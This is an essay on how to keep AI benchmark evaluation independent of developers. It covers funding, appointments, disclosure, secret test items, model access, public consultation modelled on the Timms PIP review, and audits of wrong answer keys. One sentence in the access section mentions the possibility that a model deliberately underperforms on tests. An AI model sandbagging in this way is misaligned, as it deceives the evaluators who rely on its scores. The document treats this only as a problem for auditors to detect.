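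| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retraction | Testing of a public model can't stop once it starts, and Arena publishes the score. Scores of unreleased models go privately to the developer, which may withdraw them |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several variants, with no stated cap |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas. Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, out of date, or worse and dearer than others |
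| Show users the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with more for new and leading ones. Arena adjusts the ratings to compensate |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

Arena's rules now address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A rating that includes votes from before the release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer can still try many variants and release the one that voters like best.

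### Funding

One way to stop a developer from buying influence is to separate its money from any particular test. Several developers can pay into a pool that an independent board spends, so that no company can cancel a contract over a bad result. If the pool is voluntary, its largest donor can still threaten to leave, a threat that a compulsory levy removes.

The United States has funded its accounting standards through a compulsory fee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules for how American companies report their profits. It used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. Section 109 of the Act replaced these with the fee, which publicly traded companies pay in proportion to their market value.

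The board fought over the same rule before and after the change. In 1993 it proposed that companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from their reported profits. Companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts. When the board tried again in 2004, the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to limit the rule, but the board kept it and it took effect.

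The levy may have helped, but so did Enron and the other accounting scandals, which had made it harder to argue for flattering accounts. And in 2009, when members of Congress pressed the board during the financial crisis to relax its rules on valuing distressed assets, it gave way within about three weeks of a hostile hearing. A levy protects a standard-setter from companies that might withhold money, but not from legislators who can change its powers. It also doesn't remove an interest that all the payers share. For example, AI developers might all prefer a dangerous-capability test with a threshold that is easy to stay below.

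Direct payment can work if the contract protects the evaluator. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It reported that the model scored 2% on the hardest tier. This shows that a paid evaluator can publish a poor result, but it is little evidence of how an evaluator would treat a client that provided most of its income.

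Developers sometimes pay evaluators for other services. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines private evaluators that hide some or all of their methods, including Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers. Funding evaluation through a levy would not end that business relationship.

If reviewers refuse developers' money and nobody replaces it, there will be fewer good tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever produces a good benchmark captures only part of its value to society and so invests too little in it. They propose publicly funded institutes with legal protection from the companies under test. Their pay data come from micro1, which recruits expert evaluators and would probably benefit from such spending, but the argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on those data.

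### Appointment and removal

Independent funding achieves little if the tested companies choose the reviewers. Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. They serve renewable two-year terms and publish declarations of interests. The panel can alert the Commission to models that may carry systemic risk and help develop benchmarks.

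The panel cannot change the legal criteria itself. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds for systemic risk, and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Developers have no vote at any stage, but the Commission chooses the experts, decides whether to renew their terms and writes the revision. Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission to act.

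A US case shows that the power to appoint a committee's members can undo other safeguards of its independence. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines, and federal law ties insurance coverage to its recommendations. Its members served fixed terms and were subject to conflict-of-interest rules. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members, and two days later he named eight replacements. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every newborn be vaccinated against hepatitis B at birth.

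The fixed terms gave the members little protection because the official who appointed them could also dismiss them. Conflict-of-interest safeguards are meant to protect independence, but Kennedy used such conflicts to justify dismissing every member at once, saying they had damaged trust in the committee. A better rule would allow removal only for specific misconduct by an individual member, with written reasons and a right of reply.

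Staggered terms slow down a takeover of the panel. If a 12-member panel replaces three members a year, a new appointing official needs three annual rounds to choose a majority. Splitting appointments between several bodies, such as a legislature, a scientific academy and a regulator, makes a takeover even harder. A legislature could still abolish the panel, but it would have to do so openly.

Government evaluators face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do not depend on developers for their core funding, but both sit inside government departments. In 2025 both governments renamed their "AI safety" institutes and changed their priorities, and the British one dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. A government may reasonably set priorities for its own institute, but when it also has a stake in the result, as in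 the Timms Review, which a minister co-chairs, an outside appointing body is more credible.

### Disclosure, recusal and the right to publish

Disclosure takes little effort and has to come early. The FrontierMath contributors needed to know about OpenAI's involvement before they wrote problems, because some might have declined to contribute. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. A useful disclosure names everyone who paid for the test, owns the items, has seen them or can delay the results. It lets readers judge a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

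Recusal goes further by keeping a person with a conflict out of a particular decision. For instance, a mathematician who consults for one developer could still check a geometry problem, but not vote on whether to drop items that this developer's model fails. A related rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires most trustees of the accounting standard-setter to have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. Such a gap makes a reviewer less likely to still be loyal to an old employer. It does less to keep reviewers from favoring a developer they hope to work for, which calls for a similar gap after they leave. These rules shrink the pool of experts, which can be a serious loss in a narrow field.

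Evaluators also need the right to publish without the developer's approval. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. But in its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that no other report on its website had this condition. The disclosure at least allowed readers to take the condition into account.

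Developers have legitimate secrets, and a report on dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. A contract can give the developer a fixed period, say 30 days, to request that specific details be removed, and leave the final decision to the evaluator or an arbitrator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A common standard helps an evaluator refuse a contract that doesn't meet those conditions, since other evaluators that have adopted the standard will refuse it too. It helps less if the developer can find an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

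### Secret items and public procedures

Keeping test items secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors or bias. Esposito and Zhang resolve much of this conflict by keeping live questions secret while letting outsiders see who governs the benchmark, how the operator chooses question writers, how it checks for contamination and when it retires items.

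In their model of benchmark decay, they assume that publishing the items speeds up the loss of validity, while publishing the procedures makes the operator more accountable and so improves renewal. If openness about procedures raised renewal from 0.15 to 0.18 a period, for example, a benchmark that loses 30% of its validity each period would settle at a validity of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The assumption about items is well supported, since models do worse on new questions than on familiar ones of the same type. There is less evidence that openness about procedures leads to better items.

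Someone other than the developers being tested should hold the secret items. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend giving evaluation a base outside the leading AI companies, with held-out items under strict access controls. They list RAND among the organisations already doing some of this work, so RAND could gain from the funding they recommend.

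A custodian can also prove that it has not altered the test after seeing the results. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Benchmarking is Broken* as part of PeerBench, a design for a secure benchmark, which they have prototyped. Before testing, the custodian runs the items and answers through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publishes the codes. After testing, it releases a random selection of items, and anybody can recompute their codes. If even one character of an answer has changed, the codes will not match. But matching codes do not prove that the original answer was right, or that the custodian kept it from a favoured developer.

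Running a test can reveal its questions to the developer. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so every question an evaluator asks passes through the company's systems. This is probably why Epoch AI, citing data security, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider. It could do so only because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. For a closed model, the evaluator can ask for a contract that bars the developer from keeping a record of the questions, but compliance is hard to verify.

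Wohnig and colleagues propose running every model in a sealed environment that the evaluators control, so the questions never leave it. This is the strongest protection, but developers would have to hand over their models, which are their most valuable property, or accept a secure facility that both sides trust. A simpler precaution is to divide the secret questions into batches, use each batch for only a few rounds, and then publish it. Outsiders can then check the old questions for errors, and a leak spoils only one batch.

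### Access to the model

Independent evaluators need access to the models they test. Arena requires at least 30 days of access and removes a model from the leaderboard if its developer withdraws it sooner. This rule works because developers want to appear on the leaderboard, so it would not work for a test of dangerous capabilities that a developer would rather avoid.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can face a fine. The US and UK institutes began with voluntary agreements instead. These are quicker to arrange and may cover unreleased models, but a company can let its agreement lapse after an unwelcome result.

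Poor access can also distort a score. When Epoch AI tested a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of technical errors, and Epoch marked them as wrong. The model scored 10%. If it would have solved those 21 problems at the same rate as the others, the errors lowered its score by less than one percentage point. If it would have solved all 21, they lowered its score by about seven points. An access agreement should therefore cover reliability and speed as well as permission.

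How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to establish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that studies how to audit AI companies, has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest requires only brief, limited access, while the highest calls for continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels help readers of audit reports, because "independently tested" can mean anything from a week of prompting the model to an inspection of internal records. Even deep access leaves some doubt about whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

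### Re-running a sample

Developers run many tests themselves because outsiders can't repeat them all. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submissions. Each developer would submit its scores with the settings, random seeds and other details needed to repeat the test, and another evaluator would review the submission. If a repeated result fell outside the original margin of error, the case would go to a governing body, which would settle disputes and log the outcome.

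With purely random selection, a developer that falsified one submission would have a 2% chance of facing a re-run. If it falsified ten, the chance that at least one was re-run would be about 18%. Raza and colleagues improve on this by choosing more of the submissions that are close to a safety limit. In their framework, a system that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets the lowest safety rating, so a reported rate of 19% would be more likely to be checked.

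They also want to check every participating organisation at least once per cycle, but re-running 2% of submissions may not be enough. A thousand submissions would mean only 20 re-runs, so if 40 organisations took part, at least half would go unchecked. It would be better to set a minimum number of re-runs per organisation first and work out the percentage from that.

A re-run catches invented scores, careless mistakes and some kinds of selective reporting, but not memorised answers, which the model will reproduce the second time too. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but do not eliminate it.

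### Outside testing and regulatory capture

In late 2026, some developers asked governments to require more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require the leading companies to accept outside testing and evaluators inside their labs, and would let governments block risky training. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither Google nor Meta signed.

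Amodei's plan would deal with access, which is the hardest thing for an evaluator to obtain alone. Evaluators who work inside a lab see more than outsiders do, but they come to know its staff and may want to join them. They therefore need to be employed by someone else, rotate regularly and wait before taking a job at the lab. The Paris Call promises testing "where appropriate" without specifying who decides when that is, and the promise adds little if the developer decides.

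David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that would ruin a small one, and a company that helps to write the criteria can tailor them to its own strengths. The risk is serious if the leading developers draft the criteria, choose the evaluators and pay them directly, but smaller if a public body appoints the reviewers, companies pay a levy that rises with their size, and the duties start only above a high level of capability.

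The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. But developers choose the evaluators themselves, and may go without if they search and find nobody qualified, which leaves them a way to influence the review. A public register of approved evaluators, with a regulator assigning one to each model, would close that gap.

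### Do only developers have the expertise?

Developers often object that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to judge their models. Outsiders do largely lack access, but developers control it, so this is a reason to guarantee it. Outsiders lack the knowledge in some areas but not in others. For example, AI companies have no special authority on writing hard mathematics problems or on deciding how many points a medical answer should lose for omitting a warning. Writing the problems takes mathematicians, and Epoch AI found dozens outside the AI companies. Deciding the medical scoring takes doctors and patients.

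Developers tend to know which settings and supporting software get the best performance out of their models, and an outsider who gets these wrong may underestimate a dangerous ability. Reviewers can ask the developer for its recommended set-up, run the test with both that and a standard one, and publish both scores. Epoch AI did something close to this with Grok 4, when it followed xAI's advice on the maximum length of each response and told readers so.

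Some of the best evaluators will be former employees of AI companies, because that is where many people learn the work. Banning them all would make the panel easier for developers to mislead. It is safer to admit them after a waiting period, keep them in a minority, and exclude them from votes that affect a former employer. Current employees can submit evidence and point out errors, as long as the reviewers publish what they receive and the developer gets no vote on the result.

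## Taking advice from the people affected

A review needs evidence from developers' employees, but also from people who use an AI system or whose loan or medical treatment depends on one. These people see faults that reviewers may have no other way to find. Most of them also have something to gain or lose from the criteria, so reviewers should be required to consider their advice but free to reject it.

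| Group | What it knows | What may bias its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What they really ask, and which answers they misunderstand | They may trust a fluent answer that is wrong |
| People subject to AI decisions | What a wrong decision costs, and which facts the system missed | They gain from criteria that favour them |
| Domain experts | Which answers are right, and which errors are dangerous | They may overrate their own specialty |
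| Developers | Which settings suit the model, and where the marking goes wrong | They gain from criteria that suit their models |
| Deployers, such as a hospital that buys a system | How it performs with real staff and workloads | They want their purchase to look sound |
| Regulators | Which decisions depend on the score | They may prefer criteria that are easy to enforce |

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds journalists, who spread benchmark scores, and the workers who write and label test items, often for low and unstable pay. These workers could tell reviewers which answers they had to guess.

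Branford and Kraft use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of oppression to argue that benchmarks strengthen rich labs at the expense of smaller ones and of marginalised users. They also argue that high scores make AI look too complicated for users, journalists or policymakers to help shape. Their most concrete evidence is an analysis Kraft co-wrote of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. The analysis shows what the test writers left out, but it doesn't show that consulting the people affected would have fixed the problem. A panel recruited from the test writers' own institutions would probably have missed the same things.

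### Four forms of input

An open call for evidence gives affected people the least power. Anyone may reply, but the reviewers choose the questions and write the conclusions. It works well for finding errors, because one person with the right knowledge can spot one. Humanity's Last Exam offered a public bounty for faulty questions in early 2025, and by April it had been cut from about 3,000 questions to 2,500, partly in response.

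An advisory panel of a dozen or so people sees drafts and meets the reviewers several times. Its members can press a point and check whether the next draft reflects it. The reviewers still set the agenda and can disband the panel.

A standing council is permanent and has seats for opposing interests, such as employers and workers. It can raise a subject itself, and the law may require the government to consult it before changing the criteria.

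Co-production gives affected people the largest role. They help choose the questions, interpret the evidence and draft the recommendations, much as charities once drafted alternative descriptors for the Work Capability Assessment. Whoever commissioned the work can still reject the recommendations.

This order is based on who writes the advice. Ranking by lasting influence would change it, because a co-production group usually disbands once it reports, whereas a council is still there months later, when officials turn a vague recommendation into exact criteria.

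### From question to published answer

When a public body consults people, English courts expect it to ask while the proposal can still change, give them enough information and time to reply sensibly, and take their replies into account. An AI review can follow the same rules in five steps.

The reviewers first recruit participants. They publish what they are looking for and pay people for their time, since otherwise only those whose employers support them can afford to take part. Then they publish the questions, along with anything that is already fixed. In its interim report, the steering group of the Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) called for honesty about what can change, what can't and how decisions will be made. It helps to ask for cases as well as opinions, because a transcript of a bad answer that got full marks is more useful than a complaint that the marking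 is unfair.

Sorting the replies takes the most skill, because people usually mix facts with values. The table sorts three invented replies about the earlier burn rubric (running water +5, when to see a doctor +3, ice −4).

| Submission | Claim of fact | Claim of value |
|---|---|---|
| A burns nurse wants the penalty for ice doubled because ice damages skin | Ice damages burned skin | The harm deserves 8 points rather than 4 |
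| A patient group wants 6 points for saying when to see a doctor because people wait too long | Many people with burns seek help too late | Getting help in time matters more than cooling the burn |
| A developer says its model loses points for warning people against ice | The model judge misreads warnings as recommendations | None |

Reviewers can check factual claims by consulting medical studies or by re-marking a sample of answers by hand. On questions of value, they have to make a choice and explain it. If they accept the patient group's request, they should also publish how the change affects the results. In the earlier example, this one change made answer A fail and answer B pass.

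The last step is to answer each main point in public. US federal agencies have to do this when they make rules, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Reviewers can group similar replies and publish a log of each point, who raised it, and what the reviewers decided and why. The number of people who make a point is useful evidence of what people value but little evidence of whether a factual claim is true, so one correct report of a wrong answer key should outweigh a thousand letters defending it.

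Reviewers can also publish a draft and consult again. The Timms Review (2026) released its emerging recommendations in September, two months before the final report. In an open letter, *Timms Review co chair update September 2026*, Farquharson, Brennan and Timms (2026) promised to identify where the proposals needed to change.

### Who replies to an open call

Suppose a test affects 10,000 people, and 500 of them belong to an organised group. If 40% of the group's members reply but only 1% of everyone else does, the reviewers receive 200 replies from the group and 95 from the rest. About two-thirds of the replies then come from 5% of the people affected.

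Some campaigns go further and submit comments from invented people. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. Reviewers could once catch much of this by looking for identical wording, but a language model can now word every fake comment differently.

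Honest replies can also be unrepresentative. FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation* describes a 2025 consultation on disability benefits by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which drew 47,983 responses. A plan to tighten the criteria for Personal Independence Payment dominated the responses, although the government had not formally asked about it. Among responses that addressed the plan, 52% supported keeping the existing criteria. That percentage is weak evidence of public opinion, because those who stood to lose had the most reason to write. But the responses showed that the government had left out the question people cared about most, and they helped persuade ministers to pause the change.

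Reviewers need a random sample to learn how common a view is. The Timms Review commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to survey 2,039 working-age disabled people. FE News reports that 55% preferred a mix of cash and services, 41% wanted only cash and 4% wanted only services. Chance alone would shift the larger figures by only about two percentage points either way. The review's open call drew 19 times as many responses but couldn't have produced a comparable estimate, because people chose whether to respond and a larger number of responses doesn't correct for that.

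The results also depend on who was eligible for the sample. More than 90% of the open call's responses about claiming PIP described the experience negatively, while an official survey found that 85% of PIP customers were satisfied overall. But that survey covered only people with an active award, so it left out everyone whose claim had failed. Neither figure measures the share of all claimants who had a bad experience.

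Random samples include few people from small groups. A sample of 2,039 disabled people would include about two with a condition that affects one in a thousand. Reserved seats make sure that somebody speaks for such a group, but the organisers decide which groups get seats, and one member can't represent everyone with the condition. A review of any size therefore needs both random sampling and reserved seats, as well as an open call to catch problems that nobody thought to ask about.

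### How the Timms Review worked

The review came out of a failed attempt to change the criteria without this kind of advice. In June 2025, more than 100 Labour MPs threatened to vote against the plan to tighten PIP. According to The Independent's *PIP review lead gives update on planned changes after Labour U-turn*, Sir Stephen Timms, the minister for disability, announced during the debate that the government was backing down. The government then promised a review co-produced with disabled people, on a scale it had never tried before.

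Timms co-chaired it with Sharon Brennan and Clenton Farquharson, who had both worked for years on disability and health policy. The three chose 12 more members from over 340 applicants. Almost all of the 12 had experience of disability or a long-term health condition. The group agreed to vote on key decisions, with a quorum of eight. Its principles ruled out ranking professional knowledge above personal experience.

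The minister was only one of 15 members, but his department, DWP, had further influence because it served as the secretariat, ran the call for evidence, summarised the replies and advised on which ideas it could deliver. Reading all 38,713 replies at five minutes each would take one person more than 3,200 hours, and members worked on the review for only a few days a month. They could look up any original reply, but in practice they depended on the department's summaries.

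The review was not strictly independent, because the department that runs the test supplied a co-chair and the staff, and many members came from the group being assessed. An AI review can more easily separate the people affected from the party being tested. The test assesses the developer's model, but the results affect users, so users can help draft the criteria without putting the developer in charge.

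The review heard from more than 40,000 people and organisations in all. Besides the call for evidence and the survey, it held 26 sessions with experts and drew on 138 workshops that local organisations ran using a kit. Another 15 workshops in September and October 2026 tested the draft recommendations with 224 people. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Shaping recommendations workshops* (2026) reports that between 81% and 97% of participants gave each of the 14 draft recommendations at least 8 out of 10, and that every recommendation averaged at least 8.6.

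Scores this high don't help much in choosing between recommendations, just as it's hard to rank the best models with a saturated benchmark. Participants scored each recommendation separately, so they could support one without giving less support to another. If the organisers had asked them to divide 100 points among the 14 recommendations, they would have had to show their priorities.

The discussions were more useful. Participants said DWP already had a framework for its decisions but staff often ignored it, and that disabled claimants often did not get the adjustments they were promised. If they are right, better rules will change little unless staff are also better trained. An advocacy service was the most popular recommendation, but participants also asked where its money and trained staff would come from.

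### What the review concluded

The final report, published on 24 November 2026, found that PIP was no longer fit for purpose. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives three reasons: the assessment concentrates on what people can't do and handles fluctuating conditions badly, awards don't consistently match the extra costs people face, and the benefit leaves too little room for personal solutions.

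The report made 15 recommendations for the present system and proposed a new assessment of people's barriers, aspirations and extra costs, but did not write the new criteria. LBC reports that, besides independent scrutiny, the report called for rigorous testing of the criteria and protection for existing claimants during the change. The food bank charity Trussell (2026) had already suggested widening the remit of the Social Security Advisory Committee, an official body, to allow more scrutiny.

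The same day, the government accepted the fast track for severe conditions and the cut in repeat reviews. The evidence for cutting reviews was strong. According to FE News, the share of reviews that changed nothing rose from 40% in the financial year ending 2018 to 75% in the year ending 2026. Neither the fast track nor the cut in reviews alters a descriptor, a weight or a pass mark.

By early December 2026 the government had not given a fuller response. The Department for Work and Pensions had promised one "in the coming weeks", before the White Paper, in *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). Ministers will probably accept many of the short-term recommendations, according to a report in The Times cited in The Week's *Why is it so hard to get disability benefits right?*

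### Fixed terms, missing costs and a dissent

Two conditions were set before the steering group met. PIP would remain a cash benefit without a means test, and the recommendations had to fit within official forecasts of spending on it. In London Loves Business' *Labour’s disability benefits review branded a ‘complete farce’ as £47bn bill looms*, critics on the right argue that the first condition ruled out the most obvious savings from the start. BUDS, a disability group, objected to the second because the number of disabled people is growing.

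Timms had said in 2025 that the review was not meant to deliver cuts but would have to stay within the spending projections. Fixed terms are acceptable if people know about them before deciding to take part, and these were public. The ceiling was also less tight than it sounds, because PIP spending is forecast to rise from £32.1 billion in 2026/27 to £41.5 billion in 2030/31, according to LBC.

The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research body, warned that a simpler claim process would bring more applicants and higher costs unless the government also tightened the criteria. In *Why the Timms Review is the wrong answer to PIP*, Pickles (2026) complains that the report avoids trade-offs and doesn't define "serious, well-evidenced conditions". The missing definition matters because the government has already accepted the fast track without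 saying who qualifies for it.

Disabled people's organisations made almost the same criticism for the opposite reason. In Disability News Service's *Disabled people’s organisations warn Timms Review ‘is hiding PIP cuts’* (2026), Tracey Lazard of Inclusion London calls the review "the closest the government has come to coproduction with disabled people", but fears that the lack of detail will let ministers make cuts. An economist at the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, told LBC that the wording leaves the government room to say there must be winners and losers. The vagueness probably helped a divided group to agree, but it also left the hardest decisions to people outside the group.

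The final report records that one member of the steering group, Jean-André Prager, disagreed with the recommendation that disabled people should co-produce the detailed design of the changes. Prager, who used to advise prime ministers on disability benefits, supported involving disabled people in policy but thought co-production could not settle eligibility, implementation or the use of limited public money. This argument is strong on eligibility and money, since taxpayers and people who use other public services also have a stake. It is weaker on implementation, because claimants know better than anyone which forms and appointments go wrong.

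Others doubted that the review had enough time. NSUN's *Not in our name*, from a network of people with experience of mental ill health, asked how anyone could truly listen to more than 40,000 people in less than six months. Benefits and Work's *Timms review interim report still no clue with 25 working days left* counted the working days left after the interim report. The last workshop ended on 7 October, less than seven weeks before the final report came out, which left enough time to adjust recommendations but not to write new descriptors and try them on real cases.

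### A council with opposing interests

The UK's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council has advised ministers since the 1940s on a benefit for people whose jobs have injured them or made them ill. Claimants don't have to prove that their employer was at fault. By law, the council has equal numbers of members representing employers and workers. Independent experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and law also sit on it. Ministers normally have to send the council draft regulations before they change the scheme, and the council can also take up a subject on its own initiative.

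Much of its work concerns a list of diseases, each paired with the jobs that can cause it. Ministers may add a disease only if it is a risk of the job rather than one that everybody shares, and if they can attribute individual cases to the job with reasonable certainty. This is simple for mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always due to asbestos. Many other diseases look the same whatever caused them, so the council turns to statistics and usually looks for evidence that the job more than doubles the risk. The reason is a short formula:

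share of cases due to the job = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The relative risk (RR) is the rate of the disease among people who do the job divided by the rate among similar people who don't. If the job raises the risk by half (RR = 1.5), it accounts for a third of the workers' cases. It accounts for half at RR = 2 and two-thirds at RR = 3. Above 2, any one worker's illness is more likely than not to be due to the job. Some epidemiologists object that this calculation misses cases in which the job only brought the disease on earlier.

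The threshold contains a value judgement that "more likely than not" is certain enough. Because the council doesn't reopen that judgement for each disease, the members representing employers and workers can concentrate on whether the studies are sound. An AI council could similarly agree, for example, to add a penalty to a medical rubric whenever a type of omission more than doubles the number of patients who seek help too late. Members would then argue about the evidence for each omission, and a developer couldn't complain that the rule had been invented to hurt its model.

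Ministers don't have to follow the council's advice and can take years to act on it. In May 2014 it recommended listing Dupuytren's contracture, which bends the fingers towards the palm, for people who work with vibrating tools, but ministers didn't add the disease until December 2019. A statistical threshold also disadvantages people in jobs that few researchers have studied. The same problem would arise with most AI systems, because companies replace them before anybody has collected years of data on the harm they do.

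Filling the seats would also be harder in AI. Employers and workers have long-established organisations that can suggest members, but most people who use a chatbot or are turned down for a loan by an algorithm belong to no such organisation. Patient groups, unions and consumer associations could fill some of the seats, and a lottery among users could fill others.

### Public and expert advice on AI tests

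AI has nothing like this council yet. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, comes closest to a standing structure. It develops its tests in working groups open to companies, academics and civil society organisations. Open membership brings in a wide range of knowledge but, like an open call, it favours people whose employers pay them to attend. A tenants' group or a patients' charity usually can't send someone to every meeting.

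Benchmarks in specialist fields depend heavily on experts. For HealthBench, the rubric-based test of health conversations, OpenAI recruited 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 separate criteria. *PanCanBench*, the pancreatic cancer test, took its 282 questions from real patients. Patients therefore influence what the test covers, while specialists decide what a good answer contains. This division is reasonable for medical facts but less so for weighting the criteria, because patients may have different priorities from doctors on matters such as plain language or honesty about a poor prognosis.

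At least one company has changed its standards for its models in response to public opinion. In August 2025 OpenAI published an experiment with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked alternative answers to contested questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those the document implied. Where the two differed, OpenAI considered changing the text. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others, and explained why. A model judge can mark answers against the Model Spec, so the document can serve as a rubric, although it is not a benchmark.

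The experiment shows that this kind of consultation is affordable and can lead to specific changes. It was not an independent review, because the developer chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. No well-known AI benchmark has had its weights or pass mark set by a representative sample of the public.

Few benchmark operators could afford anything like the Timms Review, and most disputes don't need it. An open call for error reports and a few specialists to check them are enough to deal with wrong answer keys. Deciding what a test should measure takes longer discussion, which suits a panel of users, experts and deployers. Reviewers setting weights can ask a random sample of users to divide a fixed number of points among the criteria, and publish the result beside the experts' weights. A pass mark that triggers legal duties justifies a standing council, because people on both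 sides of the threshold will want to revisit it whenever the models improve.

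## Auditing test items and answer keys

An open call for error reports finds only the errors that people happen to notice, whereas reviewers in an audit search the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, 2% of the problems in that mathematics benchmark had known, uncorrected errors. Eight months later, after an audit, Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

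Auditors first screen every item with cheap automatic checks to flag those that may be faulty. Experts then examine the flagged items without knowing which models failed them, and further reviewers resolve any disagreements. Finally, the benchmark's operator repairs or removes the faulty items.

### When models agree against the answer key

The simplest screen compares the answer key with the answers of several strong models. If the models all choose C and the key is B, either they share a mistake or the key is wrong.

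This screen works well on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with an estimated error rate of 6.49%. The estimate comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025), for which fourteen experts re-annotated 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects. Some errors were clerical, as when the original source gave B as the answer and MMLU stored C. Other questions lacked the context needed to answer them.

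On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a preprint that used models to find test questions whose answer keys might be wrong. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given.

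One disputed question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that only net exports fall. This is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP doesn't change.

The screen was precise but missed most of the known errors. Experts had already corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them (40%). If the screen catches 40% of all wrong keys and it found 63, there are about 158 in total. The two audits together found 114, so more than 40 wrong keys may remain. The true number could well be higher, since the errors experts notice are probably also the easiest for models to detect.

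Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight AI answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three common question sets, and 79% of the time on a set written for specialists. The paper counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the key, so wrong keys may explain some of these cases, but they are unlikely to account for a rate as high as 79%.

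Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three vision models to check MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about pictures. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and it wasn't the one in the key. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items. Agreement among twelve models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent reviewers. The researchers treated the 134 questions as candidates for review, not as errors.

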